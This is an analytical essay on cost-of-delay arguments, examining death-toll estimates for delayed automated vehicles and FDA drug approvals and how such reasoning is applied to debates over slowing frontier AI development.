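# Cost-of-delay arguments for automated vehicles, medical AI and frontier AI

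## What the cost-of-delay argument says

A cost-of-delay argument holds that when a life-saving technology is slowed, people die whom it would have saved in the meantime. Critics of drug regulation developed the argument. Advocates of automated vehicles (which need no human driver on watch in the conditions they were designed for) adopted it, and opponents of AI regulation now use it too. Its central quantity is the delay cost, meaning the deaths, injuries or lost life-years that result when a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have.

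In the newspaper article *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer (2026) extend the argument from cars to AI. Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, and Thierer is a fellow of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. They begin by noting that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, which would have created a federal framework for evaluating automated vehicles, overridden some state rules and given the vehicles a path into interstate commerce. Safety advocates objected that the public would become "crash test dummies", and unions, trial lawyers and insurers also opposed the bills. Neither became law. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented every later death, and they don't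 estimate how many they would have prevented, but they think it clear in hindsight that earlier deployment in more places would have saved many people. They use the phrase "invisible graveyard", taken from the older debate over drugs, for people who cannot be identified but who died because caution held back something that would have saved them.

The article then applies the argument to AI. When Frazier and Thierer wrote, more than 1,500 AI proposals were pending across the United States, on subjects including chatbot speech, algorithmic pricing, robot taxes and the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that many of these bills repeat the error of 2017 by assuming that the status quo is worth keeping, and could delay tools that would help with some of society's worst problems. They conclude that Congress should stop the states from regulating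 how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. The article cites a number of deaths in its argument about cars, but its argument about AI names no disease and no number of people, so it relies mostly on the likeness between the two cases. Part of the AI argument also appeals to competition with China, which is a separate argument and would need an answer even if no lives were at stake.

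### The premises

Without the history, the reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are dying now, from a cause that one can name.
2. The technology would prevent some of those deaths.
3. The policy postpones the technology.
4. The postponement buys too little safety to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.
5. So the policy costs lives on balance.

Premises 1 to 3 give a number of deaths, but the objection to the policy also requires premise 4. Every safety check takes time, so without premise 4 the argument would count against crash tests and clinical trials as well as bad laws.

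Frazier and Thierer defend premise 4 by pointing to later results. They write that automated vehicles are now far safer than human drivers, and that the people who equated slowness with safety in 2017 were therefore wrong. But legislators did not have those results in 2017. Showing that Congress made a bad decision, rather than an unlucky one, requires a version of premise 4 that people had reason to believe at the time.

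Thierer's institute, R Street, made a cost-of-delay argument in 2018 in *Slowing down driverless cars would be a fatal mistake*. It was replying to Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, who wanted automated vehicles kept on private tracks until they proved safer than human drivers. Marchand relied on California's record of disengagements, which occur when a human test driver takes over from the machine. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, had reported 63 of them in more than 350,000 miles in 2017. R Street replied that companies define disengagements differently, and that Marchand had cut the data into groups of fewer than 20 cases. It also objected to the burden of proof he set, which it saw as an application of the precautionary principle. R Street describes that principle as the rule that innovators must prove their technology harmless before they may use it. Citing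 a RAND report, it said that collecting enough miles on private courses would take several decades, while driving on public roads supplied the data used to improve the vehicles.

This is a better defence of premise 4 than hindsight, because it explains why waiting would add little safety when much of the safety comes from driving. But the evidence for it was thin. R Street pointed to hundreds of Waymo taxis that had carried passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix since November 2017 with nobody in the driver's seat and no reported accident. Deaths are so rare per mile driven that a few months in the suburbs of one city could not have shown whether those taxis would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

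### The formula

Almost every death count in this debate comes from one multiplication, whether or not the writer sets it out:

delay cost = yearly deaths × share within reach × share prevented × years of delay

In a hypothetical country, 1,000 people die on the roads each year. Automated vehicles could take over the trips that account for a fifth of those deaths, and they would prevent half of the deaths on those trips, after subtracting any they cause. If a law delays the vehicles by three years, the cost of delay is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 3, or 300 lives.

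Premise 4 needs a second calculation. If the three years of extra testing make the vehicles permanently better, so that they prevent 60 per cent of the deaths within their reach instead of 50, they save another 20 people a year. After 15 years, those additional lives saved equal the lives lost to the delay. But if the vehicles would have improved as much on the road within those three years, the delay never makes up for the lives lost. The formula is the same in both cases, but the result depends on how the technology gets safer, which cannot be determined by counting present deaths.

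Timing also matters, because fleets take years to grow. Suppose the invented country needs ten years of steady growth to reach its full saving of 100 lives a year. A three-year delay postpones all of that growth and still results in 300 more deaths in total, but only 45 of them occur in the first three years. The other 255 occur over the following decade, while the fleet is smaller than it would have been without the delay. Multiplying the full yearly saving by the number of years just after a law failed therefore places most of the deaths too early, and greatly overstates the deaths within those years.

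Each factor requires a different kind of evidence. The firmest number in the driving case is yearly deaths, at just under 40,000 (278,000 over seven years). Even here the formula needs a forecast, since it assumes that the toll would have stayed the same without the technology. Frazier and Thierer grant that seat belts, bumpers and back-up cameras have made crashes rarer or milder, but argue that the benefits of such measures are limited because human drivers will never have all-round vision or perfect attention.

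The share within reach depends on where the vehicles can run, how fast companies can build them, who would ride in them and what the law allows. Frazier and Thierer count just ten cities that have authorised automated vehicles, and Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026) describes 34 differing and often incompatible state laws. The magazine is suspicious of the SELF DRIVE Act before Congress, which it treats as a bill that incumbent firms wrote for themselves, but it concedes there is "something to" the claim that faster deployment saves lives, since human error causes most road deaths.

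The share of crashes due to human error is not the share that automated vehicles would prevent, because a machine never drives drunk but may make mistakes that a sober driver would not. Estimating the share prevented requires comparing crashes between automated and human drivers on similar roads. The best-known figures come from Waymo. In *Building Trust Through Transparency*, Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026) report the company's claim of 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and warn that the data are self-reported. The R Street Institute's *AMERICA DRIVES Act addresses need for a national autonomous vehicle policy framework* cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re and others in which Waymo's taxis had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims, and repeats an economist's interpretation that they are ten times safer. Neither percentage measures deaths. The journalist David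 Zipper, one of the more prominent sceptics of the technology, sees valid reasons to think that computers could drive more safely than people, but in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) he concludes that we don't know whether they do.

Working backwards through the formula is a quick way to test a headline number. The Washington Examiner's op-ed on the new bill, *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026), invites readers to imagine a law that saves more than 30,000 American lives a year. About 40,000 people die on the roads each year, so the formula's two shares must multiply to at least 75 per cent. Even if Waymo's 91 per cent held for deaths, automated vehicles would have to reach more than four fifths of all fatal traffic. They would need to have replaced most other vehicles, which no law could bring about in its first years.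 R Street was far more careful in 2018, when it wrote that decades of delay could lead to the loss of "tens of thousands of lives", on a conservative reckoning. Some 800,000 people would die on the roads over two decades, so this implies that the vehicles would have saved at most an eighth of them. Neither advocate states the two shares, but their combined values differ at least sixfold, even though both estimates start from nearly the same yearly toll.

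### Baselines, opportunity costs and statistical lives

The years of delay are the hardest factor to estimate, because they depend on what would have happened without the delay, which nobody can observe. For the 2017 bills, one would have to know how soon the vehicles would have been ready and which obstacles the bills would have removed. Frazier and Thierer call the opponents' fears for state safety powers "rubbish", arguing that the bills covered only the design, construction and performance of the vehicles and left states plenty of room to regulate. They add that the bills could have gone further against restrictive state and local rules. But the less the bills would have changed, the less of the delay since 2017 one can attribute to their failure.

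Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice gives up. Frazier and Thierer argue that inaction has an opportunity cost, because a legislature that does nothing forgoes whatever the technology would have done. But the idea applies to speed as well as to caution. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) starts, as many critics of a slowdown do, from the promised cures that AI has not yet delivered, and then blames the way the companies use their computing power. It cites an estimate that frontier developers devote less than 40 per cent of that power to running their systems for users, and says the rest goes towards AI that builds its own successors. It calls for developers to commit at least 75 per cent to businesses, researchers and the public, and for the government's Genesis Mission, to which several developers have pledged $2.4 billion in computing,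 to aim at curing cancer. If the op-ed is right, premise 3 fails for one kind of slowdown, because holding back self-improving AI would not postpone cures and might bring them forward. That depends on how much medicine today's models can do, and the op-ed's evidence on this point is progress in mathematics.

The distinction between identified and statistical lives explains why the harm from delay attracts so little notice. If a measure lowers the yearly risk of death by one in 10,000 for each of a million people, it saves about 100 lives a year, and nobody will ever learn whose. Those are statistical lives, whereas a pedestrian whom a robotaxi runs over is an identified one. People who die in ordinary crashes also have names, but nobody can say, even afterwards, which of them an automated vehicle would have saved.

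The public pays attention to identifiable victims, but not to all of them. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), Smith told the US Senate about a three-year-old in hospital whose pregnant mother had been killed by a drunk driver. He said the family is not famous because some 100 Americans die in traffic every day, and the country hardly seems to care until the talk turns to something like automated driving. R Street observed in 2018 that a crash involving an automated vehicle makes headlines whoever is at fault. Officials who approve a technology too early will therefore face known victims and their families, but they will see the people harmed by late approval only as a statistic. The cost-of-delay argument rests on the moral assumption that officials should count both groups equally. Someone who thinks it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one will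 not accept that assumption without further argument.

### Why the argument matters in late 2026

The heads of leading AI companies have begun to ask for slower development, and the US president has refused to impose it. In September, Donald Trump dismissed their call (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). He softened in early November, telling CBS that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle the technology (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

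The company leaders do not deny that delay does harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He accepts something close to premises 1 to 3 but rejects premise 4, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), at the end of November, he still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answered for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that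 making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Even a five-year delay would make the last factor in the formula more than forty times as large as a six-week delay would.

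## Drug regulation and the invisible graveyard

In the United States, no company may market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective. The agency can err by approving a drug that turns out to be harmful or useless (a type I error) or by delaying one that would have helped (a type II error). Either error can kill patients, and since the 1970s critics have argued that the FDA tries so hard to avoid wrongful approvals that its delays kill more people than its caution saves.

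### Why regulators fear wrongful approval

A German company introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and it went on sale in more than 40 countries. In 1960, the FDA received an application to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, held up the application while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and in 1961 news came from abroad that the drug caused severe birth defects. It had deformed thousands of children in other countries. In the United States, where some doctors had given it to patients experimentally, it deformed 17, according to Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023).

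Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Under the 1938 law, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and its application went through automatically unless the FDA refused it. After 1962 the company also had to show that the drug worked, and it could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it. Critics call this ironic, since thalidomide raised a question of safety and the old law had already kept it out. They are right about the effectiveness rule. But Kelsey's delay did a great deal of good, even though her questions were about nerve damage rather than harm to unborn children, because that harm came to light among patients in other countries while she waited. One country can benefit from waiting in this way, but if every country had waited, only a trial in pregnant women would have exposed the danger.

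Sam Kazman drew a different lesson in *Deadly Overcaution*, published in 1990 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group in Washington. He argued that FDA staff had come to treat every new drug as another thalidomide. Reviewers face headlines and congressional hearings if they approve a drug with unforeseen side effects, but suffer no consequences if they keep asking for more data, because the patients who die in the meantime have never heard of the drug. Kazman quoted Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner of the 1970s, who could not find a case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug. Schmidt said that hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count.

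*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, on the website FDAReview, quotes Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. He said that in the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend genetically engineered human insulin for approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

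Schmidt and Miller give good evidence of the pressure on the FDA to be cautious. It is harder to say whether that pressure makes the agency too cautious overall, because drug companies push the other way. They lose sales with every month of review, and they know exactly which application is waiting. Sometimes patients know too. The FDA had already approved the AIDS drug AZT in a record 107 days when AIDS activists demonstrated at its headquarters in October 1988, and it then made experimental drugs somewhat easier to get. Kazman treats AIDS as an exception that gay Americans won by political organisation. If he is right, the bias he describes depends on whether patients know they are waiting.

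### Drug lag

In the 1970s the physician William Wardell measured how far the United States trailed Britain, which had similar medical standards, in introducing new drugs. The gap became known as the drug lag. Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna found that 98 drugs had reached only one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971, and that 77 of those had reached only Britain. The economist Sam Peltzman looked at drugs that reached both countries. On average, they came out in the United States six months earlier than in Britain from 1962 to 1965, but 15 months later from 1966 to 1971. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in America between 1977 and 1987, 114 were already available in Britain, where they had come out more than five years earlier on average.

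Kazman, who collected these figures, blames the 1962 law. The lag shows only that Americans waited, but premise 4 concerns what they gained by waiting. If the wait had protected them, Britain should have had to withdraw many more drugs for safety reasons than the United States. Lasagna and the other researchers who did the 1977–87 count found only a small difference, and concluded that it did not support the claim that delay protects the public. This is the best evidence in Kazman's article, although it is a count of withdrawn drugs, not of the people they harmed.

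### How to count deaths from a delayed drug

Kazman wanted somebody to publish, with each important approval, an estimate of how many people had died during the review. His worked example was misoprostol, which the FDA approved in December 1988. It prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers cause, often in people who take large doses for arthritis. The FDA put deaths from these ulcers at 10,000 to 20,000 a year. The drug reportedly prevented 94 per cent of the ulcers, and the review took nine and a half months, or 0.79 of a year. Put into the delay-cost formula, the figures give:

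low estimate: 10,000 × 1 × 0.94 × 0.79 ≈ 7,400

high estimate: 20,000 × 1 × 0.94 × 0.79 ≈ 14,900

Kazman rounds this to between 8,000 and 15,000 lives. Setting the share within reach to 1 assumes that every patient at risk takes misoprostol from the first day. Kazman admits that this didn't happen and may never happen, but he replies that the review delayed the whole growth in use by nine and a half months, whatever level it finally reaches. He is right about the timing, and the same reasoning held for the slowly growing fleet of automated vehicles, but the number of lives lost still depends on the final level. If only a third of the patients at risk ever take the drug, the estimate falls to about 2,500 to 5,000 lives.

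The 94 per cent figure is less reliable. It is a reduction in ulcers, but the calculation treats it as a reduction in deaths. Most ulcers are not fatal, and the drug may not prevent fatal ones at the same rate. The calculation also attributes the full nine and a half months of delay to the FDA, which means it compares the FDA's review with no review at all. A case for faster review can count only the months that faster review would have saved.

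Kazman's figures for streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, are better founded because they are based on deaths. About 700,000 heart-attack patients entered American hospitals each year, 9 per cent of them died there, and the drug cut those deaths by 18 per cent. That works out to about 11,000 lives saved a year, or 22,000 over a two-year review, again assuming that every patient gets the drug.

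Part of the same episode supports the FDA. In 1985 researchers stopped a trial because a newer clot-dissolver, TPA, looked so superior to streptokinase that they thought it unethical to withhold it. Two years later the FDA's advisers voted against TPA because they wanted evidence that patients lived longer, not just that their clots dissolved. The journal Science attacked this demand in an editorial. By 1990, as Kazman reports in a footnote, a new study had cast doubt on whether TPA worked any better than the older drug. He takes the disagreement as a reason to leave the choice to doctors and patients, but it is at least as good a reason to measure survival.

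Writers who repeat these counts often change them. Econlib (2017) gives Kazman's 8,000 to 15,000 as lives "a year", and NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest* puts the delay to misoprostol at more than three years, apparently by counting from when the drug first went on sale abroad. The Independent Institute attributes at least 50,000 American deaths to the late arrival of beta blockers, which lower the risk of a second heart attack, while the economist Walter Williams, in Creators' *FDA Policies Kill*, puts the total as high as 100,000. Williams starts from the FDA's statement, on approving such a drug in 1981, that it might save up to 17,000 lives a year, so his total assumes about six years at the maximum rate. Kazman dates the delay from 1967 to 1976. The FDA had approved one beta blocker, propranolol, in the late 1960s, and doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes,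 so Americans were not entirely without beta blockers during the delay. For interleukin-2, a kidney-cancer drug, the effectiveness itself is assumed. Williams repeats a calculation by Kazman that if the drug would have helped 10 per cent of the dying, its delay may have contributed to 3,000 early deaths.

Wardell had himself estimated in 1978 that one beta blocker, practolol, could be saving 10,000 American lives a year. He was answering Donald Kennedy, then the FDA's commissioner, who had defended the delay because some beta blockers might cause tumours and needed long animal studies first. Practolol's British maker had by then withdrawn the tablets from general use because they severely damaged the eyes and the lining of the abdomen in some patients. Wardell believed that doctors could now keep the side effects trivial compared with the lives saved. Other beta blockers later protected heart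 patients without causing that harm, so his figure suits the class of drugs better than it suits practolol. The withdrawal doesn't support Kennedy's reasoning either, since the harm that led to it was not the one the FDA was testing for.

In 1985, Dale Gieringer compared the deaths caused by regulatory delay with the harm that regulation prevents, in a passage that FDAReview reprints among its *Quotations*. He estimated that delay led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, and that American regulation prevented 5,000 more casualties a decade than foreign regulation, or 10,000 at most. A casualty in his sense need not be a death, which strengthens his case, though he asked readers to treat the results with caution. His lowest estimate of deaths from delay is about twice his highest estimate of casualties prevented, and assuming complete uptake can introduce a larger error than that.

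### Who named the graveyard

It is unclear who first used the phrase "invisible graveyard". Kazman wrote of invisible victims but not of a graveyard. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, used the phrase in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* in August 2015 without crediting anyone. But *Making Sure New Medicines Are Safe, Effective, and Approved Quickly* (Bate, 2023) and ResearchPod's *Can a free-to-choose medicine pathway improve patient treatment?* attribute it to Bartley Madden, a long-standing campaigner for looser drug laws, without saying when he first used it. Madden may have coined it. He was writing about drug regulation well before 2015, and his *Breaking the FDA Monopoly* (2004) proposed letting informed patients buy drugs that had passed only the first round of safety tests.

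The medical researcher Thomas Chalmers used a graveyard metaphor to make the opposite point. In a passage quoted by a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, he pointed to the "graveyard of discarded therapies" as a sign of how many patients had benefited from being assigned to a trial's control group and so missing the new treatment.

### Pricing the two errors

Tabarrok's article was a commentary on *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), in which Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo of MIT proposed a more careful way of weighing the errors. Drug trials conventionally allow an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck, whether the disease is mild or fatal. Montazerhodjat and Lo asked what that chance should be if the harm from both kinds of error were counted. Their method, Bayesian decision analysis, assigns a loss of health to each way a trial can go wrong,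 weights it by its probability, and finds the trial design with the lowest expected total loss.

They suppose that a drug either works, by a fixed and modest amount, or does nothing and has side effects, and that the chances are even. Take a disease with N patients and a trial with n patients in each of its two arms, one on the drug and the other on a placebo or the existing treatment. The costs are then:

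- N × c₁ for approving a useless drug, where c₁ is the average harm of side effects per patient
- N × c₂ for rejecting a drug that works, where c₂ is the severity of the disease
- n × c₁ for the trial itself if the drug is useless, because n people take it for nothing
- n × 0.00004 × N × c₂ for the trial itself if the drug works, because each extra recruit keeps every patient waiting a little longer

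Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate the severity of each disease from US data on the burden of disease in 2010. They add the deaths from a disease to the years that people lived with it, with each year weighted for disability from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). They then divide the sum by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gives c₁ = 0.07, which they use for every drug.

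A trial produces a score that averages zero for a useless drug and some higher number, d, for one that works. Larger trials have a larger d, because they separate good drugs from useless ones more clearly. The regulator approves any drug whose score clears a cut-off, and the cheapest cut-off is

d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d

If the two errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. The cut-off falls as the disease becomes more severe. For pancreatic cancer, d is 2.83, so the halfway point is 1.42. The disease is about ten times as severe as the side effects, which lowers the cut-off by 0.82 to roughly 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96. More than a quarter of useless drugs would pass. For prostate cancer, d is 4.34 and the halfway point is 2.17. The disease counts as slightly less severe than the side effects, so the cut-off rises by 0.08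 to 2.25.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the US, 2010 | 22,670 | 3,709,700 |
| Severity, c₂ | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Best number of patients per arm | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best false-positive rate | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance that a working drug passes | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The severity of pancreatic cancer accounts for much of the leniency towards drugs that treat it. The strictness towards prostate cancer drugs comes almost entirely from the larger trial, which is worthwhile when millions of people will live with the result. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), published four years later, replaces the single figures with ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

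Tabarrok took the analysis as proof that the FDA is far too conservative, and thought it understated the case, since costly trials also discourage companies from developing drugs. The full results are more mixed. Montazerhodjat and Lo examined 25 diseases, and for 20 of them the best false-positive rate is above the usual 2.5 per cent. But the other five, for which the usual standard is too lax, include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease, and make up about three quarters of all the cases. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial is also larger than a conventional one with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working drug. The best policy in the model is therefore usually to test more and then apply a lower bar for approval, whereas Tabarrok wants faster approvals.

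The leniency towards pancreatic drugs also depends on how the model prices a rejection. The price is the whole severity of the disease, as though the rejected drug would have abolished it. Yet a "working" drug in the model shifts patients' measured response by only an eighth of a standard deviation, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between patients. Suppose that such a drug would remove a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer. The price of rejecting it falls to 0.07, the same as the price of side effects, and the best false-positive rate drops to somewhere around 4 or 5 per cent. (The model gives 4.5 per cent to a form of viral pneumonia with that severity and about 15,000 patients.)

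The assumption that a drug has an even chance of working matters as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60 per cent of candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the best false-positive rate would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent, so a useless drug would be more likely than not to pass. If only one in eleven worked, the ten-to-one odds against a drug would fully offset the tenfold difference in harm between the disease and the side effects.

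The direction of the result is still convincing: people with a fatal disease and no treatment should accept a greater risk of a useless drug. The FDA already acts on this to some extent. The UCLA Anderson Review points out that the agency has discretion to vary the risk of failure it accepts depending on the patients. It can let people who have exhausted other treatments try drugs that a newly diagnosed patient might refuse. A comparison with a flat 2.5 per cent therefore exaggerates how rigid the agency is.

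### What happened when reviews got faster

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay for extra reviewers and the FDA works to deadlines. According to FDAReview's *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, the fees reduced wrongful delays without adding wrongful approvals. The article argues that the FDA withdrew more drugs in the 1990s only because it had approved more, and that the rate of withdrawal did not rise. It is partly a reply to Willman (2000), a prize-winning Los Angeles Times investigation that described the FDA as a former watchdog that had become the industry's partner, and warned that some of the new remedies "are proving lethal". The article objects that Willman counted the deaths from drugs approved too soon but ignored the deaths that quicker approval had prevented.

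The objection is fair, but a steady withdrawal rate is weak evidence of safety. Withdrawals can come years after approval, so a count made around 2000 misses the later ones. The painkiller Vioxx, for example, went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A single drug with millions of users can also do more harm than ten that few people take. Writing about Vioxx, the Center for Progressive Reform complained that the campaign for faster approval had singled out one part of the FDA's work.

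Research since then supports both sides. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that faster reviews under the act had saved more years of life than were lost to drugs later withdrawn. In the same year Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. Both findings can be true, because faster review can save lives on balance even if the rush before a deadline leads to worse decisions. In that case the FDA could keep most of the gain by hiring more reviewers and letting hard cases run past the deadline.

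Accelerated approval lowers the evidence required, which a quicker review does not. The FDA lets a drug for a serious condition onto the market based on a stand-in measure, such as tumour shrinkage, and expects the company to confirm the benefit later. For many cancer drugs approved this way, later trials never showed that patients lived longer. Even if such a drug poisons nobody, patients put up with its side effects and may miss out on a better treatment. Counting its early arrival as lives saved is the same mistake as counting ulcers as deaths in the misoprostol estimate.

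### Which error gets corrected

Tabarrok has another argument for a lower bar. Doctors and researchers keep observing patients after a drug goes on sale, which is how they discover harmful effects, so wrongful approvals get corrected. A drug that the FDA turns down has no users and produces no more evidence, so wrongful delays are almost never corrected. If he is right, a regulator that weighs both errors equally when it decides will be too strict.

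The swine flu vaccine of 1976 fits his account. When the FDA approved the vaccine, it did not know that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. NCPA counts 532 cases, 32 of them fatal, and the mistake became notorious at once. Kazman also cites a government audit that found that more than half of the drugs introduced between 1976 and 1985 had side effects that were discovered only after approval. No feasible trial would have detected all of these side effects.

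But somebody has to notice the harm. Paralysis after a vaccination is easy to notice, as were the deformities caused by thalidomide, but a heart attack in a middle-aged Vioxx user looks like any other heart attack. A useless drug for a fatal disease is even harder to detect, because its victims die of the disease they already had. In the 1930s, patients wrote testimonials for Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy. Sharfstein (2017), in The Milbank Quarterly, recalls a display that set the testimonials beside the same patients' death certificates. Wrongly approving such a drug would therefore add to the invisible graveyard too. Roger Bate, who shares Tabarrok's view of the FDA, reports that 57 per cent of the cancer specialists and family doctors he surveyed found the agency's monitoring of drugs already on sale slow, hard to use and irrelevant.

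Some delays end, as they did when the FDA eventually approved misoprostol, streptokinase and the beta blockers. Critics could count the deaths from these delays only because other countries had used some of the drugs first. Tabarrok's claim is strongest for drugs that no country approves, because there is no such record of their use.

His argument also depends on being able to recall the product. Withdrawing a dangerous drug doesn't undo the harm already done, but it protects future patients. When withdrawal can't stop the harm, as with some of the dangers that precautionary writers have in mind, the asymmetry is reversed, because a regulator can end a wrongful delay by granting approval later but can't correct a wrongful approval.

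## Counting the lives lost to late automated vehicles

Unlike a drug, an automated vehicle keeps changing while a regulator studies it, because engineers correct its software when they find a mistake and can send the correction to the whole fleet. Holding the vehicles back may therefore slow the improvement that the regulator is waiting for. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to count the deaths that such a delay would cause. Waymo still cites RAND's modelling as a reason not to wait for perfect vehicles.

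### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves compared three rules for when companies may sell automated vehicles to the American public. The most permissive rule allows sales once the vehicles are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and the other two require 75 and 90 per cent.

For any one year, the model in Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) works like the delay-cost formula without the years of delay. It multiplies the deaths expected without automated vehicles by those vehicles' share of all miles and their safety advantage per mile. It repeats this calculation for every year, letting each term change. The user supplies the growth of travel, the changing safety of ordinary cars, the date and pace of adoption, any extra travel that automated vehicles encourage, their safety at release and afterwards, and whether owners can upgrade vehicles they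 have already bought. Kalra and Groves calculate how many people would die under a given set of assumptions, without forecasting any of these inputs.

Kalra and Groves tried 500 sets of assumptions. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10 per cent rule could prevent thousands more deaths than the stricter rules over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. In the short term it did better under nearly all the assumptions. In the long term the stricter rules never did better, and in many cases they led to more than half a million additional deaths. Because the 500 sets largely agree, the result doesn't depend on a single set of assumptions. But the share of sets that favour the 10 per cent rule isn't the probability that it would save more lives, since Kalra and Groves chose which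 assumptions to try.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. With early release, sales begin in 2020, when the vehicles are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of all miles by 2060, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. With late release, sales begin in 2040, when the vehicles are already nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, so they reach 80 per cent of all miles in 30 years, but they have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

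The late vehicles save 520,000 fewer lives almost entirely because they start 20 years later. If we assume for simplicity that adoption grows linearly, by 2070 the early vehicles have covered the equivalent of 24 years of all American driving, and the late ones 12 years. That two-to-one ratio almost matches the ratio of lives saved. Safety at release hardly matters, because few of the vehicles are on the road while they are still mediocre.

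The result therefore depends on how long a strict rule would make people wait, which in turn depends on the assumption that vehicles improve much faster after deployment. Kalra and Groves reasoned that the software learns from unusual situations, and that widespread use would supply far more miles than developers' small fleets, which in 2017 had a safety driver in each car. If a company could instead get from 10 to 90 per cent in a few years of testing, a strict rule would delay deployment by only those few years. Kalra and Groves accept this. They found that about the same number of lives would be lost either way if the vehicles could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but they thought such improvement implausible.

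Their advice was milder than the headlines. Kalra warned that a backlash against one bad crash could bring the industry to a halt, and might then cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She and Groves also knew of no accepted way to tell when a vehicle had reached a threshold, which is a particular problem for the permissive rule. Human drivers kill little more than one person per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive some 20 billion miles, on a rough calculation, to show that it killed 10 per cent fewer. A regulator applying that rule would have to judge from injuries, minor crashes and simulations. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a company that develops automated vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the work.)

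### Deaths per day of delay

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who once advised Google's self-driving project, made a cruder calculation in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. He estimated that a year's delay would kill 10,000 to 20,000 more Americans, and between 300,000 and a million people worldwide. A single day would kill 30 to 80 Americans and 1,000 people elsewhere. (Eighty a day would be 29,000 a year, which is more than his own yearly figure.)

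Templeton gets these numbers by shifting a growth curve. He assumes that the vehicles start at a quarter of one per cent of their eventual share of traffic and double every year, reaching their full share in nine or ten years. Starting a year late means reaching full share a year late, so the lives lost to the delay equal the number the vehicles would save in one year at full scale. Most of the people he counts as victims of a day's delay would therefore die about a decade after the delay.

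He then asks how much risk would be worth taking to go faster. Suppose a prototype kills one person every million miles, about 80 times the rate of a human driver. Over 100 million miles of testing, it would kill 100 people. A mature vehicle might kill one person every 500 million miles. If such vehicles replaced a trillion miles of human driving a year, annual deaths from that driving would fall from 12,500 to 2,000. That would save 10,500 lives a year, or about 29 a day, so the 100 deaths in testing would be offset if the testing brought the mature fleet forward by four days.

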